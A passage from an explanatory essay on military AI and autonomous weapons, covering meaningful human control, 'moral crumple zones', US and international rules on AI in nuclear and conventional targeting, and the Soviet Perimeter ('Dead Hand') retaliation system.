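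The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to protect themselves and don't act out of anger or revenge. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Russia, which has a reason to praise autonomous weapons because it opposes new restrictions on them, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that they had big humanitarian advantages.

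A fair comparison should include how often an army would use each method. If a machine halves the number of civilians killed per strike but makes strikes so easy that the army carries out three times as many, civilian deaths rise by half. A government also needs evidence that the machine is safer. The case for letting the machine decide is strong in air defence under regular attack, because the attacks can provide that evidence and shooting down an unmanned missile doesn't involve choosing a person to kill. For a nuclear launch, nobody can show that a machine would save lives, so a government gives up no proven benefit by keeping a person in charge.

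People who believe a person should decide even if a machine decides better can accept some loss of life as a result, since societies often accept worse results to protect rights or fair procedures. But they should say how large a loss they would accept. Few people would want a person to make every interception decision if that doubled the deaths in their own city.

### A person who is there to take the blame

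A person who approves a machine's decisions may have little control over them and still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to Elish, the operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

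Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening, although the plant's design had misled them.

The same could happen to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target. If a strike kills civilians, the officer is easier to blame than the people who designed the system and set the pace of work, because the officer's name is on the approval. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship and started a war, the analyst who used the chatbot might have taken most of the blame. Adding a human approver can therefore appear to solve Sparrow's problem but lead to the wrong person being punished.

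In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. An approver who doesn't know how the system chooses targets fails the second condition.

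Meaningful control requires time, information and the power to refuse. An officer who gets 40 recommendations an hour has at most 90 seconds for each. If checking one properly takes ten minutes, the army needs at least seven officers or far fewer recommendations. The officer also needs to see the options the system rejected and to have evidence that doesn't depend on the system. Otherwise, the system could narrow the choice before the officer sees it (the "triage trap").

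An officer has the power to refuse if saying no stops the attack and won't ruin the officer's career. An army could check how often officers refuse and what happens to them afterwards. If officers have approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, the machine may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped checking. Tests with errors planted in the recommendations would help show which.

People can have meaningful control over a weapon without approving each shot. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants international rules to ensure that only a human can change an autonomous weapon's targets and the limits of its mission, and that people can deactivate it. A crew could meet these requirements with a missile defence system that fires by itself. They would need to make most of their decisions before the attack, and to notice during it if those decisions no longer made sense.

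### What the nuclear rules leave open

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia wasn't part of it. It also didn't define control, so a president who relied on an AI's warning, chose from an AI's list of options and then gave the order would arguably have complied.

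An American law passed the following month has a similar gap. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links it to the Lima agreement. The law states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The word "execution" limits this protection to the human steps that carry out a decision and leaves out the ones that inform it. Encode, which helped to write the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning.

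The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The law is also weaker than it may sound. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* describes it as establishing US policy, but its title includes the phrase "Sense of Congress", which usually marks an opinion rather than an enforceable duty.

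Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House passed its own version in July, but the Senate had not begun debate by then, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include limits on military AI.

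A total ban on using AI to inform the president would be a mistake if it made early warning less reliable. It would be more useful to require the president's advisers to show which parts of a warning came from AI and whether a separate sensor supported them. None of these nuclear rules appears to require that.

### What the rules for other weapons leave open

The Arms Control Association notes that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" required by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 have lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would add some detail by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records could help an officer blamed for the system's mistake.

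Military policy is moving towards less direct human involvement. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing in May 2026 at which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the current framework "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Waiting for a person to approve each interception could make that weapon useless.

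The US military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the directive's current wording may not last.

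International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already covers arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Experts will recommend later whether the new rules should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

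The drafters will start with a text the expert group agreed on in September, which calls for "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" before "control" as well, presumably so that nobody could argue that control by a machine was enough. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control over a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to decide what forms control should take. If the final rules allow that, states could sign the same text and still disagree about whether a person must approve a strike.

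The rules may also miss AI that advises people. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) contrasts this with a remotely operated drone whose operator makes all decisions about targets and force. An AI that recommends thousands of targets, with an officer approving each in 20 seconds, would seem to fall outside the definition too. Existing laws of war would still apply to those strikes, but a treaty limited to weapons that fire by themselves would do little about automation bias.

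### The Dead Hand

Governments may be tempted to automate nuclear retaliation because an enemy could hope to kill the people who would order it. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, to deal with this danger. It entered service in 1985, according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In a crisis, Soviet leaders could activate Perimeter in advance. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and check whether it could still contact the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not make contact, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic system but chose to leave the decision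 to launch to these officers.

Automatic retaliation is more credible because officers who have just lost their country might refuse to destroy another. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret, so it can't have deterred the United States much in this way.

Perimeter could also give Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, defended it by arguing that leaders who received an unclear warning could activate it instead of launching at once. In the earlier calculation of when a leader should wait before retaliating, launching at once was better if delay meant a loss of 50 units, and waiting was better if the loss was only 5. Perimeter could reduce the loss from delay in this way because it would retaliate even if the attack killed the leaders.

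That calculation leaves out the risk that the system itself launches by mistake. With a loss of 5 units from delay and 100 from a mistaken launch, waiting was better by 7.5 units on average. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile if activating the system adds more than a 7.5% chance of a mistaken launch. A state that keeps such a system on permanently takes this risk in peacetime too. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year would add up to about 5% over 50 years.

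A state with few missiles, a nearby enemy or slow communications has the most reason to consider automation, because it could lose its ability to retaliate before its leaders decide what to do. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The law doesn't specify that a machine would launch the strike, and officers could have standing orders to do it instead. In either case, killing North Korea's leaders might trigger a nuclear strike, even if the aim was to prevent a nuclear war.

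The main objection to a fully automatic system is that it removes the time to reconsider. Sensors may correctly detect a nuclear explosion without showing whether it was an accident, a single unauthorised launch or the start of a full attack. The enemy might telephone to explain or offer a ceasefire, but the machine would launch before anyone could consider what they said. If both sides had such systems, a mistaken launch by one could set off the other's retaliation.

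Perimeter is a poor precedent for removing people, since its designers automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to officers. Missile submarines and better-protected communications can also give leaders time to wait, without the risk that a machine will launch by mistake. But they are expensive, and the states that most need them may be the least able to afford them. Richer rivals could reduce the temptation to automate by not threatening those states' leaders and command systems.
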